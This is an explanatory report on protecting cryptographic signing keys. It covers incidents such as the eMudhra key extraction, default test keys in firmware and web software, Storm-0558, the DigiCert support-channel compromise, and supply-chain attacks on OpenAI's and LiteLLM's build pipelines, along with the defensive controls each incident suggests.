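On 19 October eMudhra wrote on Mozilla's bug tracker that the eight RSA keys from the same ceremony had taken a different path through the script and were unaffected. It withdrew this claim in November. The script hadn't shortened the RSA keys, but it had read them out of the modules too, so parts of each private key, enough to sign with, had been in the memory of an ordinary program on the ceremony computer. The company could not show from its logs what had happened to them there.

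eMudhra revoked these eight CAs too, early in November. Four had been in production since May, and the company listed 195 certificates issued from them. It gave the reason as "cessation of operation" and not as a compromised key, and participants in Mozilla's discussion have asked why. Nobody has shown that anyone copied these keys. But an owner who can't account for a private key can't promise that no one else has it, and most relying parties would rather see the certificate revoked.

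By then eMudhra had decided to stop selling website certificates worldwide, as Greig (2026) reported on 22 October in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. It has hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate.

### Default keys in shipped products

Test and sample keys let developers try out a signing system before setting up real keys. They become a problem when they end up in production, and three well-documented cases give an idea of how often this happens.

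Secure Boot checks signatures on the software that starts up a PC, and the "platform key" at the top of this system belongs to the computer's manufacturer. American Megatrends, which supplies start-up software to many manufacturers, included a test platform key in its sample code and labelled the certificate "DO NOT TRUST". *PKfail* (2024), by the firmware security company Binarly, found platform keys with such labels in more than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection. The affected images dated from 2012 to June 2024 and covered hundreds of device models. One of the private keys had leaked online, so outsiders could use it to bypass Secure Boot on every machine that shared it.

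Binarly then put a free checking tool online. By September 2024 users had uploaded 10,095 different firmware images, and 791 of them, about 8%, contained test keys. Worried owners probably uploaded more than their share, so 8% is not a reliable estimate for all computers. There seems to be no public record of an attack using one of these keys. Any manufacturer could have checked for them by searching its firmware for the words "DO NOT TRUST" before shipping.

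In February 2025, Microsoft's threat intelligence team reported that an attacker had used a publicly available machine key to run malicious code on a server in December 2024. Machine keys are secrets used by websites built with ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework. These sites send some data to the visitor's browser and get it back with the next request, and the server uses the key to check that nobody has altered the data in between. The same key both creates and checks the authentication code, so this isn't a public-key signature. Developers had copied keys from documentation and code repositories instead of generating their own. The team found more than 3,000 such keys in public, but didn't count how many servers used them. Microsoft published hashes of the keys so that administrators could check their own, and removed some samples from its documentation.

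The best count of servers using a default key is for Apache Superset, an open-source dashboard program that signs each user's login cookie with a secret. The program shipped with a default secret printed in its public source code, and anyone who knew it could forge an administrator's cookie. The security company Horizon3.ai found Superset servers on the open internet and tested whether they signed visitors' cookies with the default secret. In October 2021, 918 of 1,288 servers (71%) did. The company told the maintainers, who changed the default to a phrase instructing operators to replace it and added a warning to the program's log. In February 2023, Horizon3.ai repeated the test with four known defaults and found that 2,124 of 3,176 servers (67%) used one of them.

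More than a year of warnings had hardly any visible effect. In 2023 the maintainers changed the program to refuse to start with the default secret, but some installation templates still supplied their own fixed secret. In January 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited.

### Sample keys and passwords in AI tools

The open-source software for Content Credentials comes with a sample certificate and its private key. Its command-line program, c2patool, signs with the sample key unless the developer names another, though the documentation warns that the sample is only for development. Anyone can get this private key, but the trust list limits the damage, as it does with a self-made certificate. A validator that checks only the signature could still show a convincing record. Nobody appears to have reported a commercial generator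 that signs with the sample key, or counted how many pictures carry such signatures.

Hanno's blocklist for badkeys already includes many published example keys. A CA could check every key against such a list before certifying it, and a developer could do the same before a release.

Watermarks lack that second line of defence. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for running language models, includes a text watermark whose key defaults to a fixed number printed in the documentation. The library also supports SynthID Text, Google DeepMind's text watermark, and its published examples include a list of sample keys. When Hugging Face added SynthID Text in 2024, it warned users to store their settings privately because others could otherwise easily reproduce the watermark. If a company copied the sample keys, outsiders could forge its watermark or edit its real output until the watermark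 disappeared. Here too no misuse seems to be on record, but it would be hard to spot because a forged watermark looks the same as a real one.

Passwords often protect the systems where signing happens. MLflow, a popular open-source system for tracking and storing models, runs without a login unless the operator turns one on. The basic login option creates an administrator account with a password printed in the documentation. An outsider who logged in with that password could swap a model before the developer signs it. The number of MLflow servers that still use the password is unknown.

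In June 2025 the researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the administration pages of Paradox.ai, whose chatbot screens job applicants for McDonald's, by using 123456 as both username and password. The login belonged to a test account that nobody had used since 2019. Through that account and a second flaw, which let them request other applicants' records by number, they could have reached about 64 million records. Paradox.ai said that no one else had used the account. No signing key was involved, and the company had chosen the weak login itself rather than keeping a manufacturer's default. But a company that signs models could also have a forgotten test account, and an inventory that lists only keys would miss it.

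### Rules against default passwords

The United Kingdom has banned default passwords on consumer products that connect to the internet since 29 April 2024. Each device must have its own password or let the user set one, and manufacturers can't generate passwords by counting upwards or derive them from public information. The regulations don't count cryptographic keys as passwords, so a camera maker could comply while putting the same signing key in every camera.

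The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers much more, including software sold on its own. From December 2027 manufacturers must deliver products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act's security requirements don't single out signing keys, but a product that signs with a published key would very probably breach them. The Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which probably exempts many of the libraries that contain sample keys.

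European rules for wireless devices come closest to addressing the problem directly. Since August 2025, the EU's Radio Equipment Directive has required internet-connected radio equipment, including phones and cameras with Wi-Fi, to meet security standards. Manufacturers can show compliance by following EN 18031, which has a separate requirement against static default values for secret keys installed at the factory. That requirement would apply to many cameras that sign photographs, but not to a model that a developer publishes for download.

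In the United States, CISA's guidance is voluntary. In December 2023 it urged manufacturers to stop shipping default passwords, after attackers had used them to get into control equipment at American water utilities. A later list of bad practices from CISA and the FBI also covers passwords and other secrets written into a product's source code, which would include a signing key. The guidance is aimed mainly at software for critical infrastructure.

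## Choosing where each private key is kept

A developer can keep a signing key in a file, a secrets manager, a cloud key service, a hardware security module (HSM) or a chip inside the device that signs. This choice largely determines who could copy the key, but it has much less effect on who could use it, because some person or program must always be able to request signatures.

| Where the key lives | Who could copy it | Who could use it without copying it | Rough cost |
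|---|---|---|---|
| File in a code repository, or a variable in a build system | Anyone who can read the repository, its history or a backup; any program in the build that can read the variable | Anyone who can change the build | Nothing |
| Secrets manager | Any person or program allowed to fetch the key, and an intruder on their machines | Anyone who controls a program that fetches it | About $5 a year |
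| Cloud key service | Nobody at the customer, if the service generated the key | Anyone who may request signatures, or who can grant that permission | $12 a year, plus a fee per signature |
| HSM, owned or rented | Nobody, if the owner has made the key non-exportable | Anyone who can log in to the module | Several hundred dollars for a small device; about $26,000 a year for a rented pair |
| Security chip in a phone or camera | Someone who has the device and a way to defeat the chip | Software that controls the device, or a person who feeds it a fake scene | Around a dollar per device for a simple chip, plus certificates |

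### Files, build variables and secrets managers

An Ed25519 private key is only 32 bytes long, so it is easy to paste into a file next to the code. Git, which GitHub and most other code repositories use, keeps every past version of every file, so deleting the key later leaves it in the history and in every copy that a colleague has downloaded.

A build variable is a value that the build system passes to its steps. Storing the key in one keeps it out of the repository, and most build services encrypt the variable and blank it out of their logs. But every step that receives the variable can read it, including steps that run other people's software. If an intruder gets into the pipeline, the owner has to assume that the key has been stolen, as LiteLLM did. A password on the key file helps little when the build runs unattended, because the build then needs the password too.

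A secrets manager is a protected database that gives each secret only to approved programs and records every request. Amazon's costs 40 cents a month per secret. The key's owner can see which program fetched the key and can replace the key in one place. Once a program has fetched the key, it holds a copy in its memory, and the manager doesn't log what happens to that copy.

A program has to present a password or access token in full to use it, so the secret has to leave the place where it is stored. A signing key can stay where it is, because the machine that holds it can do the signing and return only the signature. Cloud key services, hardware security modules (HSMs) and security chips all work this way.

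A text generator may need its watermark secret for every word it writes, and sending each of those requests to a separate device would probably be too slow. The developer will therefore usually have to load the secret into the memory of the machines that run the model, and a secrets manager is then about the best place to store it.

### Cloud key services and HSMs

With a cloud key service, the provider generates the customer's key inside its own HSMs. To sign a release, the customer's software hashes it, sends the hash to the service and gets a signature back, so a model of several hundred gigabytes doesn't have to be uploaded. But because the service receives only the hash, it can't tell a genuine release from malware.

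Amazon's list price for its Key Management Service has long been one dollar a month for each key, plus 15 cents per 10,000 signatures for most types of signing key. Suppose an image generator signs 100 million pictures a year with one key:

- the key costs 12 × $1 = $12
- the signatures cost 10,000 × $0.15 = $1,500

The total is $1,512 a year. A developer that signs only a few hundred releases would pay the $12 plus less than a cent for the signatures. Setting up the permissions properly costs more than this in engineers' time, but the price of the service does not justify keeping a key in a file.

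Renting a whole HSM costs roughly $1.50 an hour. Amazon recommends at least two, so that one failure doesn't stop all signing, and running two all year costs about $26,000. In return, the customer alone decides who can log in to the modules and can require several people to approve sensitive operations. This control matters for a certificate authority's root key, but probably much less for a company that signs an app every week.

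An HSM keeps keys from leaving it only if its owner configures it to. Most HSMs can export a key in encrypted form for backup, and eMudhra's script extracted keys unencrypted.

### Key lifetimes and separate uses

NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (SP 800-57) suggests using a private signing key for one to three years. People can keep checking its signatures with the public key for much longer. NIST also says that an owner should generally use each key for only one purpose. This limits the damage if a key is stolen, and it lets the owner keep each key only as long as its use requires. An owner may need a decryption key for decades to read old files, but should destroy a signing key as soon as they stop signing with it.

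For the same reason, NIST generally advises against backing up signing keys. An owner who loses one can generate another, and the old signatures still verify. NIST makes an exception for cases such as a certificate authority's key. An Android app key is arguably another exception if the developer holds the only copy, because phones reject updates from a different signer.

Timestamp authorities follow a strict version of this idea. Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), a timestamp certificate can last more than eleven years, but the authority may sign with its private key for only the first 15 months. It must remove the key from the hardware within 18 months of the certificate's issue, with two trusted staff members as witnesses. After that, an intruder can't steal the key from the hardware, and old timestamps can still be verified.

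### The hardware rule for code signing

Until June 2023, a company with an ordinary code-signing certificate could keep the private key on a plain USB stick if it promised to unplug the stick between signing sessions. The CA/Browser Forum now requires a certified hardware module for every publicly trusted code-signing certificate. The module must meet level 2 of FIPS 140, the US government standard for cryptographic devices, or a comparable international grade. Level 2 modules must show signs of tampering, and level 3 modules, which the forum requires for certificate authorities' own keys, must also erase the secrets inside when someone opens them.

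The customer has three options. It can use its own module, often a USB token. It can use a cloud key service, if the key stays inside the provider's hardware and the account logs every access and configuration change. Or it can use a signing service, which must use level 3 hardware and check the customer's identity with more than a password.

The certificate authority also has to verify how the key is stored, not just take the customer's word for it. It can ship a token with the key already on it, or accept an auditor's report or a report on the customer's cloud configuration. The neatest method is key attestation, in which the module signs a statement that it generated the key and won't export it, and the authority checks the statement with the manufacturer's certificate. Certificates issued since March 2026 last at most 460 days, down from 39 months.

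This rule covers only certificates from public authorities, which in practice are used mostly for Windows software. Apple issues certificates to Mac developers itself, and Android developers make their own. No comparable rule applies to keys that sign model weights, so a developer could keep an app's signing key in certified hardware and the key for the model behind it in a text file.

### C2PA's two assurance levels

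For Content Credentials, C2PA writes one of two security levels, called assurance levels, into a certificate. According to *C2PA conformance program*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, a higher level means more confidence that a product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. Applicants have to describe how they generate and store keys and how they prevent abuse. The product's design determines the highest level available, but a particular copy of the product can get a certificate at a lower level.

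*How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate authority SSL.com, describes Level 1 as more flexible than Level 2. Level 2 requires hardware-backed key storage and "dynamic" evidence, meaning proof given when the product requests a certificate. A phone's chip might supply that proof through attestation. According to its documentation, DigiCert offers camera makers Level 1 certificates with the private key stored on the camera. So unless the validator displays the level, a viewer can't assume that a tamper-resistant chip signed a valid record from a camera.

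How much the levels mean also depends on who checks the applicants. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), the notes of a May 2025 talk, reports that applicants would at first only assert that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and the organisers wanted to launch quickly. According to C2PA's page, a product will undergo a conformance and security evaluation before it gets a certificate.

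Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) find in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that certification rests largely on what applicants report about themselves, with no examination of the product's functions or source code. They analysed an early version of the programme, so the checks may have improved since. Still, a written description of key storage is weak evidence, and the attestation at Level 2 is valuable mostly because a manufacturer can't produce it just by filling in a form.

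### Canon and Nikon, 2010 and 2011

Camera makers sold authentication systems long before C2PA. In Canon's system, the camera used a secret key to compute a code for each photograph, and a verification kit sold to police forces and news agencies used the same key to check the code. In late 2010, Dmitry Sklyarov of the Russian company ElcomSoft showed that he could extract these keys from Canon cameras. ElcomSoft published doctored pictures, including one of a Soviet flag on the Moon, that Canon's kit verified as original.

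In at least one version of the system, every camera of the same model used the same secret, so extracting it from one camera was enough to forge photographs from any of them and cast doubt on the genuine ones. ElcomSoft argued that Canon couldn't repair the cameras it had already sold. For future models, Sklyarov recommended doing the calculation inside a chip that never reveals the secret and preventing cameras from running other people's code.

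In April 2011 ElcomSoft also forged Nikon's image signatures. Nikon used public-key signatures, so its checking software held nothing secret, but this did not prevent forgery because the private key was in the camera. ElcomSoft extracted the key and used it to sign altered pictures that passed Nikon's check.

### A new key for every Pixel photograph

Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in August 2025, attach Content Credentials to every JPEG photograph from the built-in camera app. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe how Google got the app to Level 2:

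1. The phone's security chip, the Titan M2, generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. The phone sends Google's certificate authority the public key and an attestation. This shows that the key was born in the chip, which app asked for it, that the phone started up with genuine software, and how recently it got security patches.
3. The authority checks all this and issues a certificate.
4. The chip signs one photograph. The app never uses that key or certificate for another.

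Fresh keys mainly protect the owner's privacy. If a phone signed all its pictures with one key, anybody could compare public keys and connect a photo posted anonymously with one posted under the owner's real name. The attestation also replaces a user account, so Google's authority learns that the phone is genuine but not who owns it, and it keeps no log of internet addresses that could identify the owner. A cloud image generator has less need for fresh keys, because millions of users' pictures can share the company's key without identifying any of them.

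The design also limits the damage from a stolen key, though Google doesn't present this as a reason for it. A thief who extracted one key would have only one certificate, and any forgeries would carry the same public key as the original photograph, which never happens legitimately. Revoking that certificate would affect only one of the owner's pictures, whereas the loss of one secret at Canon affected a whole camera model.

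An attacker who controlled the phone could have it request new certificates, which would be more useful than stealing its keys. Lynch and Hanna acknowledge that the system depends on the app and operating system staying intact and patched. They do not explain how Google would identify the other certificates issued to a phone found to be compromised, and the privacy measures would presumably make that harder.

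The phone also keeps its own trusted clock, separate from the one the user can set, and signs its own timestamps when it has no connection. A photographer can then prove when a picture was taken offline, even after its certificate has expired. However, the phone has to protect another key, because anyone who extracted it could backdate pictures.

### Using a key that nobody can copy

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, finds that most devices do very little to stop an unauthorised program from using a key where it is stored. On an ordinary PC, the owner has administrator rights and can alter any program, including the one that writes the record to be signed. Phones are easier to secure because Android and iOS isolate apps from each other and can detect when someone has broken the phone's protections. Fixing PCs would mean moving parts of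 most applications into protected areas of the processor and securing the path from the camera or microphone.

Golaszewski and colleagues report that a photographer named Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. The signature was genuine and made with the camera's own key. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025.

Strong key storage also doesn't protect data that the signature leaves out. C2PA lets a device exclude part of a file from the hash so that, for example, a photographer can later remove the location. The Pixel 10 Pro excluded its GPS data. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a signed Pixel picture without needing the key in the Titan chip, and one validator on C2PA's list of conforming products displayed the false location without a warning. Google has since adopted some of their suggestions.

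Young and colleagues conclude that signing in a data centre is safer, mainly because the administrators there are trustworthy and want the service to work. That argument is reasonable for attacks by a device's own user, but less reassuring about outside intruders, given the breach at Microsoft three years earlier.

### Storm-0558 and a key from 2016

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The group had a private key that Microsoft used to sign access tokens for consumer accounts, such as Outlook.com, so it could forge tokens that Microsoft's servers accepted.

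In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that examined major incidents, reported that Microsoft had created the key in 2016. Under NIST's guideline, Microsoft should have stopped signing with it by about 2019, but the company's servers still accepted it in 2023. Microsoft replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when a replacement contributed to a large outage. It then stopped replacing them, and it had no alert for keys that had grown too old.

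A second failure made the theft far worse. Microsoft meant the key only for consumer accounts, but the software that checked token signatures didn't enforce that limit, so the key also opened business and government mailboxes.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that a signing program had crashed in 2021, leaving a memory dump that contained the key, and that staff had then moved the dump to a less protected network. In March 2024 it acknowledged that it had never found a dump containing the key. According to the board, Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including that the attackers had a quantum computer.

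The crash theory only works if the key was in the memory of an ordinary program, which an HSM would have prevented. Microsoft has since moved its token-signing keys into HSMs that replace the keys automatically. But an HSM alone would not have retired the 2016 key or corrected the faulty check. Because Microsoft doesn't know when the theft happened, it can't say how long the group had been able to forge tokens.

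### DigiCert and the certificates collected by attackers

In April 2026 attackers obtained valid code-signing certificates in the names of DigiCert's customers by targeting DigiCert's support staff, without stealing a private key from any customer. On 2 April someone posing as a customer used the support chat to send a file that looked like a screenshot but was a Windows screensaver, which runs like any other program. Security software blocked four attempts, but the fifth infected an analyst's computer, according to the summary of DigiCert's incident report in *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026).

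Staff found that machine the next day and thought they had dealt with the problem. But a second analyst's computer was also infected. It didn't have the company's monitoring software, and nobody had checked which of the exposed machines had it. The attackers controlled this computer until the middle of the month and could use it to open a support page that shows an account as the customer sees it. The page displayed initialisation codes for certificates that customers had ordered but not yet collected. Anyone with the code for an approved order could collect the certificate.

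The forum's hardware rule did not stop the attackers. They presumably generated keys on their own tokens, so the keys may well have been in the kind of device the rule requires. DigiCert's login system had a similar weakness. It tied each analyst's login to a particular computer, which stops a thief from using the login on another one, but the attackers were working on the analyst's computer.

Reports of the number of certificates differ because they count different things. heise online's *After malware attack* gives "more than twenty". Other accounts give 60. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) has the breakdown from the incident report:

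| Certificates | Number |
|---|---|
| Tied to the attackers, reported by outsiders who had found them on malware | 11 |
| Tied to the attackers, found by DigiCert's own investigation | 16 |
| Revoked as a precaution, because DigiCert couldn't confirm that the customer controlled them | 33 |
| Total revoked | 60 |

The attackers are known to have obtained 27 certificates, and DigiCert revoked 60. It revoked each one within 24 hours of identifying it and backdated the revocation to the day of issue, so that a timestamp couldn't keep the signature on any of the malware valid. DigiCert said it was lucky that an outside researcher had reported the misuse, because the report led it to the second computer.

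Better key storage by the customers would have made no difference. Published fingerprints, like those for IBM's Granite certificates, can help, because a certificate that a stranger collected in IBM's name wouldn't match them. Windows checks that an app's certificate comes from an authority it trusts, as these did, but doesn't compare it with published fingerprints.

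## Controlling what the build pipeline may sign

The attackers who tricked DigiCert's support staff never entered the systems where DigiCert's customers build and sign software. Other attackers reached such systems at two AI companies in 2026. OpenAI had to replace the certificates for its Mac apps twice within about six weeks, and malicious releases appeared under LiteLLM's name in March and again in October.

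### Why build pipelines are exposed

GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, takes its instructions from a workflow, a text file stored next to the code. A workflow that releases a Mac app goes through roughly these steps:

1. Fetch the company's own code.
2. Download the outside packages that the code uses, often hundreds of them.
3. Turn everything into an app.
4. Load the signing key and sign the app.
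5. Send the app to Apple for notarization, an automated malware check that macOS expects for apps from outside the App Store.
6. Publish the app.

A package can run its own code while the pipeline installs it. If all six steps share a machine, that code can wait for step 4 and copy the key, or it can alter the app in step 3 and let the pipeline sign the result. An HSM prevents only the copying. An intruder who can edit the workflow doesn't need a malicious package, because they can add their own step.

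One compromised pipeline can also compromise others. In March 2026 a poisoned security scanner ran in LiteLLM's pipeline, and malicious LiteLLM packages then ran in the pipelines of LiteLLM's users. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that those packages may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines.

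### OpenAI and the Axios package, March 2026

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. On 31 March 2026, an OpenAI workflow for signing Mac apps downloaded and ran version 1.14.1, a malicious version published by attackers. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) acknowledges that the workflow had access to the signing certificate and notarization credentials for ChatGPT Desktop, the Atlas browser, and the app and command-line versions of the coding tool Codex.

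OpenAI thinks the malware probably didn't get the certificate, based on when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and other factors it doesn't name. Presumably the malware ran before the certificate arrived. This is a good reason if the malware ran once and stopped, but a weaker one if it kept running in the background, and OpenAI has not published the logs that would settle the question. It hired an outside forensics firm and replaced the certificate anyway, giving Mac users about a month to update.

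Apple's records provide better evidence. OpenAI reviewed every notarization made with the old credentials and found no unexpected ones. The malware couldn't have tampered with those records, because Apple holds them. They don't prove that nobody copied the certificate, since a thief could have kept it unused or signed malware without notarizing it. But macOS blocks apps that aren't notarized unless the user overrides the warning, so unnotarized malware would have had trouble spreading.

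OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. The workflow referred to an outside component by a floating tag, a version label that the publisher can move to different code, rather than by a commit hash, which identifies one exact version. It also had no minimum age for new packages, so it would install a version published minutes earlier.

These two settings explain how the malware got in, but not why the job that ran it also received a signing certificate. OpenAI did not list this as a cause, though it later said it had further hardened the credentials its pipelines use.

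### OpenAI and the TanStack packages, May 2026

On 11 May 2026 the security company Aikido discovered an attack campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. According to LiteLLM, which checked its own exposure, the attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and of two on PyPI. The npm packages included some from TanStack, a set of open-source libraries for building websites, and one of the PyPI packages was the AI company Mistral's Python library.

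Two days later OpenAI disclosed that the malware had reached two employees' computers. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), someone then got into a limited number of internal code repositories that those employees could open, and took some credentials. The repositories contained signing certificates for the iOS, macOS and Windows apps. OpenAI also counted its Android signing keys as affected, and re-signed all its apps with new certificates.

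OpenAI doesn't say whether the signing keys were among the credentials taken. It found no malware signed with its certificates, no unexpected notarizations and no misuse of the stolen credentials. It also doesn't say in what form the repositories held the keys. This is puzzling for Windows, because under the hardware rule a publicly trusted code-signing key issued since June 2023 should have been in a certified module. The repositories may have held an older key, or only the login for a signing service.

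After the Axios incident, OpenAI had started to roll out a minimum package age and software that checks where new packages come from. The rollout was phased, and the two computers didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says those settings would have prevented the download. This is believable for the minimum age, because the malicious versions were new. The origin check might have helped less, because the malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations.

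The certificates were also stored where two ordinary employees' computers could reach them. A minimum package age makes malware less likely to get onto a laptop, but some will get through eventually, and how much it can steal then depends on where the company keeps its keys.

### LiteLLM and the poisoned scanner, March 2026

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, an open-source program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that on 19 March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a malicious version. The group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub Actions. A workflow that named one of those tags would have run the attackers' code without anyone editing the workflow.

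Five days later, on 24 March, version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 soon followed. Both searched the user's machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The attackers had uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, outside the company's release process.

LiteLLM gave three causes for the theft. All the steps in its pipeline shared one environment, so the Trivy scanner could read credentials meant for the publishing step. Those credentials, for PyPI and two container registries, were long-lived secrets stored in build variables. And LiteLLM hadn't pinned the version of Trivy, so its pipeline fetched the compromised one.

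In its first notice, LiteLLM had suspected a maintainer's PyPI account. Both explanations could be true if the token in the pipeline belonged to that account. LiteLLM presented the Trivy route only as its understanding at the time, and had asked Google's security firm Mandiant to confirm it. BoostSecurity reports that the researcher Rami McCarthy independently connected LiteLLM's pipeline to the Trivy attack and pointed to the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive as the pivot.

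No signing key was involved in March, and LiteLLM began signing its container images only afterwards. Signing the Python packages probably would not have helped, because every step ran in the same environment and the scanner could have reached the signing key too.

### LiteLLM and the unrevoked key, October 2026

On 27 May 2026 someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key, in effect the administrator's password, for an internal system called the Agent Platform. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation. They never revoked the master key, and an intruder used it 136 days later.

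The Agent Platform was an experiment in letting AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code, which required a GitHub token. Jensen and Wang write that LiteLLM had given it an unrestricted token from the GitHub organisation owner's account, when a separate account with few permissions would have been enough. Anyone who got into the Agent Platform could therefore take control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub requires people to confirm their identity again before they make sensitive changes, but it doesn't require this of a program that uses such a token.

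The sequence below combines Jensen and Wang's account with The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM exposes the master key |
| 10 October | The intruder enters the Agent Platform and takes the owner's GitHub token |
| 10 October, 22:11 | The intruder runs workflows that send out the pipeline's secrets, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers, and deletes the runs minutes later |
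| Shortly before 21 October | LiteLLM relaxes its approval rule for releases |
| 21 October, 10:08 to 11:08 | The intruder switches off protections on the release repository and points the pipeline at a lookalike source |
| 11:40 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes the container images |
| 11:53 | The intruder deletes the records of the release runs |
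| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM learns of the release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed the malicious images or pointed their tags at clean ones |

The lookalike source was a GitHub repository under the name "Berri-AI" instead of the real "BerriAI". The intruder first proposed the change in the normal way but couldn't get the approvals the release repository required, so they used the owner's token to override the requirement.

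Normally an authorised engineer starts a LiteLLM release and a special account approves it. That account works only from one physical device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM wanted to publish more often and send fixes to older versions, so it let any two engineers start and approve a release. The intruder had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

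The rule change may not have mattered. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the approval rule anyway. They believe the intruder used two engineers' tokens instead because removing the rule would have left more noticeable entries in the audit log. It is unclear whether the intruder had waited for the rule to change or was lucky.

The intruder seems to have valued the stolen credentials more than the ability to sign. Inside LiteLLM's systems, the intruder looked mainly for tokens that give access to AI models. The malicious package collected its users' credentials, and Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing which AI models stolen Amazon logins could reach. Criminals can use such logins to run models at the victims' expense. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

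### What the March changes missed

After the March attack, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and rebuilt its pipeline to run tests, security scans and publishing in isolated environments. It also pinned its GitHub Actions components to specific versions, moved towards short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its container images. These were sensible responses to a poisoned scanner that reads a stored token.

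Isolating the publishing step and using short-lived credentials did little against someone with an owner's access to the repositories. Isolation doesn't help if the intruder can control what the step publishes, and the pipeline obtains the short-lived credentials legitimately for each release. The signature on the malicious images was valid because LiteLLM's own pipeline had made it.

LiteLLM's March plan to reduce the number of sensitive variables in its pipeline came close to stopping the October attack. The intruder could still create a new branch, add a workflow to it and collect the GitHub tokens of two engineers. LiteLLM had also deleted about 6,000 old branches to keep attackers from misusing them, but anyone with an owner's token can create new ones.

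The company also hired the security firm Veria Labs to audit its main product and review the pipeline changes, and LiteLLM started a bug bounty that pays researchers for reporting supply-chain weaknesses. The intruder got in through a side project that had a powerful token, not through the product or the pipeline.

According to Jensen and Wang's account of the October attack, the protections on the release weren't independent, because the owner's token could switch off each of them. LiteLLM had written on the day of the attack that the attacker had needed to defeat several independent security controls, but it has since marked parts of that post as inaccurate. This dependence on one token seems the most useful lesson of the four incidents, and it affects how much each of the following controls is worth.

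### Fixed versions

The simplest control is to name outside components by hash. A workflow that refers to a component by a 40-character commit hash gets exactly that code or an error, whatever happens to the tags. LiteLLM did this for GitHub Actions within days of the March attack, and the same change fixed the floating tag at OpenAI. Package managers can do the same with a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages pull in.

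LiteLLM says the March incident did not affect its official container image because the image's build used fixed versions of its dependencies. Users who installed LiteLLM without specifying a version during those 40 minutes got the malicious one, as did some who had only installed another program that depended on it.

A fixed version stays safe only until someone updates it. Teams usually use automated tools to propose updates, and a developer who accepts a malicious one without checking it fixes the build to that version. Fixing versions also doesn't help if the attacker controls the developer's own source. In October the container images were malicious too, because the pipeline built them from the lookalike repository.

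### Waiting before installing new packages

A minimum package age makes the package manager ignore any version younger than a set limit. This works because people tend to discover malicious packages quickly. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM's March releases after about 40 minutes and the October release after 1 hour and 43 minutes, so a one-day limit would have blocked them all.

Malware can still be found if everybody waits, because security companies look for malicious packages themselves. Machluf reported the October release 26 minutes after it reached PyPI. The waiting period probably works reasonably well as long as those companies keep looking, though it would not stop malware designed to stay quiet for a week.

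A stronger objection is that a new version may repair a flaw attackers are already using, so a team that waits stays vulnerable. LiteLLM argues that AI agents have made this worse, because attackers can immediately work out from a published patch how to exploit the flaw. It plans to give customers fixes for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. Most teams will want an exception for urgent fixes, and somebody has to decide which ones qualify.

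The setting also has to cover every machine that installs packages. OpenAI had to configure its pipelines and laptops separately, and the TanStack malware reached two laptops that didn't have the setting yet.

### A signing service that checks requests

A company can move signing out of the build pipeline and into a separate service that holds the key and installs no outside packages. The pipeline builds the app and sends it to this service. The service is useful mainly if it refuses bad requests, which an HSM can't identify because it receives only a hash.

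Suppose LiteLLM had had such a service in October, and the pipeline had asked it to sign version 1.107.0. Before signing, the service could have:

- identified the workflow from a token signed by GitHub, and ignored anything that the workflow said about itself
- compared the source repository with a short fixed list
- checked that the code came from a protected branch and that two people had reviewed it
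- asked a person to approve the release
- written the request to a log that the pipeline couldn't delete

The second check would have failed because "Berri-AI/litellm" wasn't on the list. A program that compares names exactly would catch the extra hyphen, which a tired reviewer could miss. The log would also have survived when the intruder deleted the run records.

This assumes that the GitHub owner's token couldn't change the service. If the service read its list from a file in a repository, the intruder could have edited the file. The service needs different administrators, or at least different logins, and a company with a small engineering team may struggle to arrange that.

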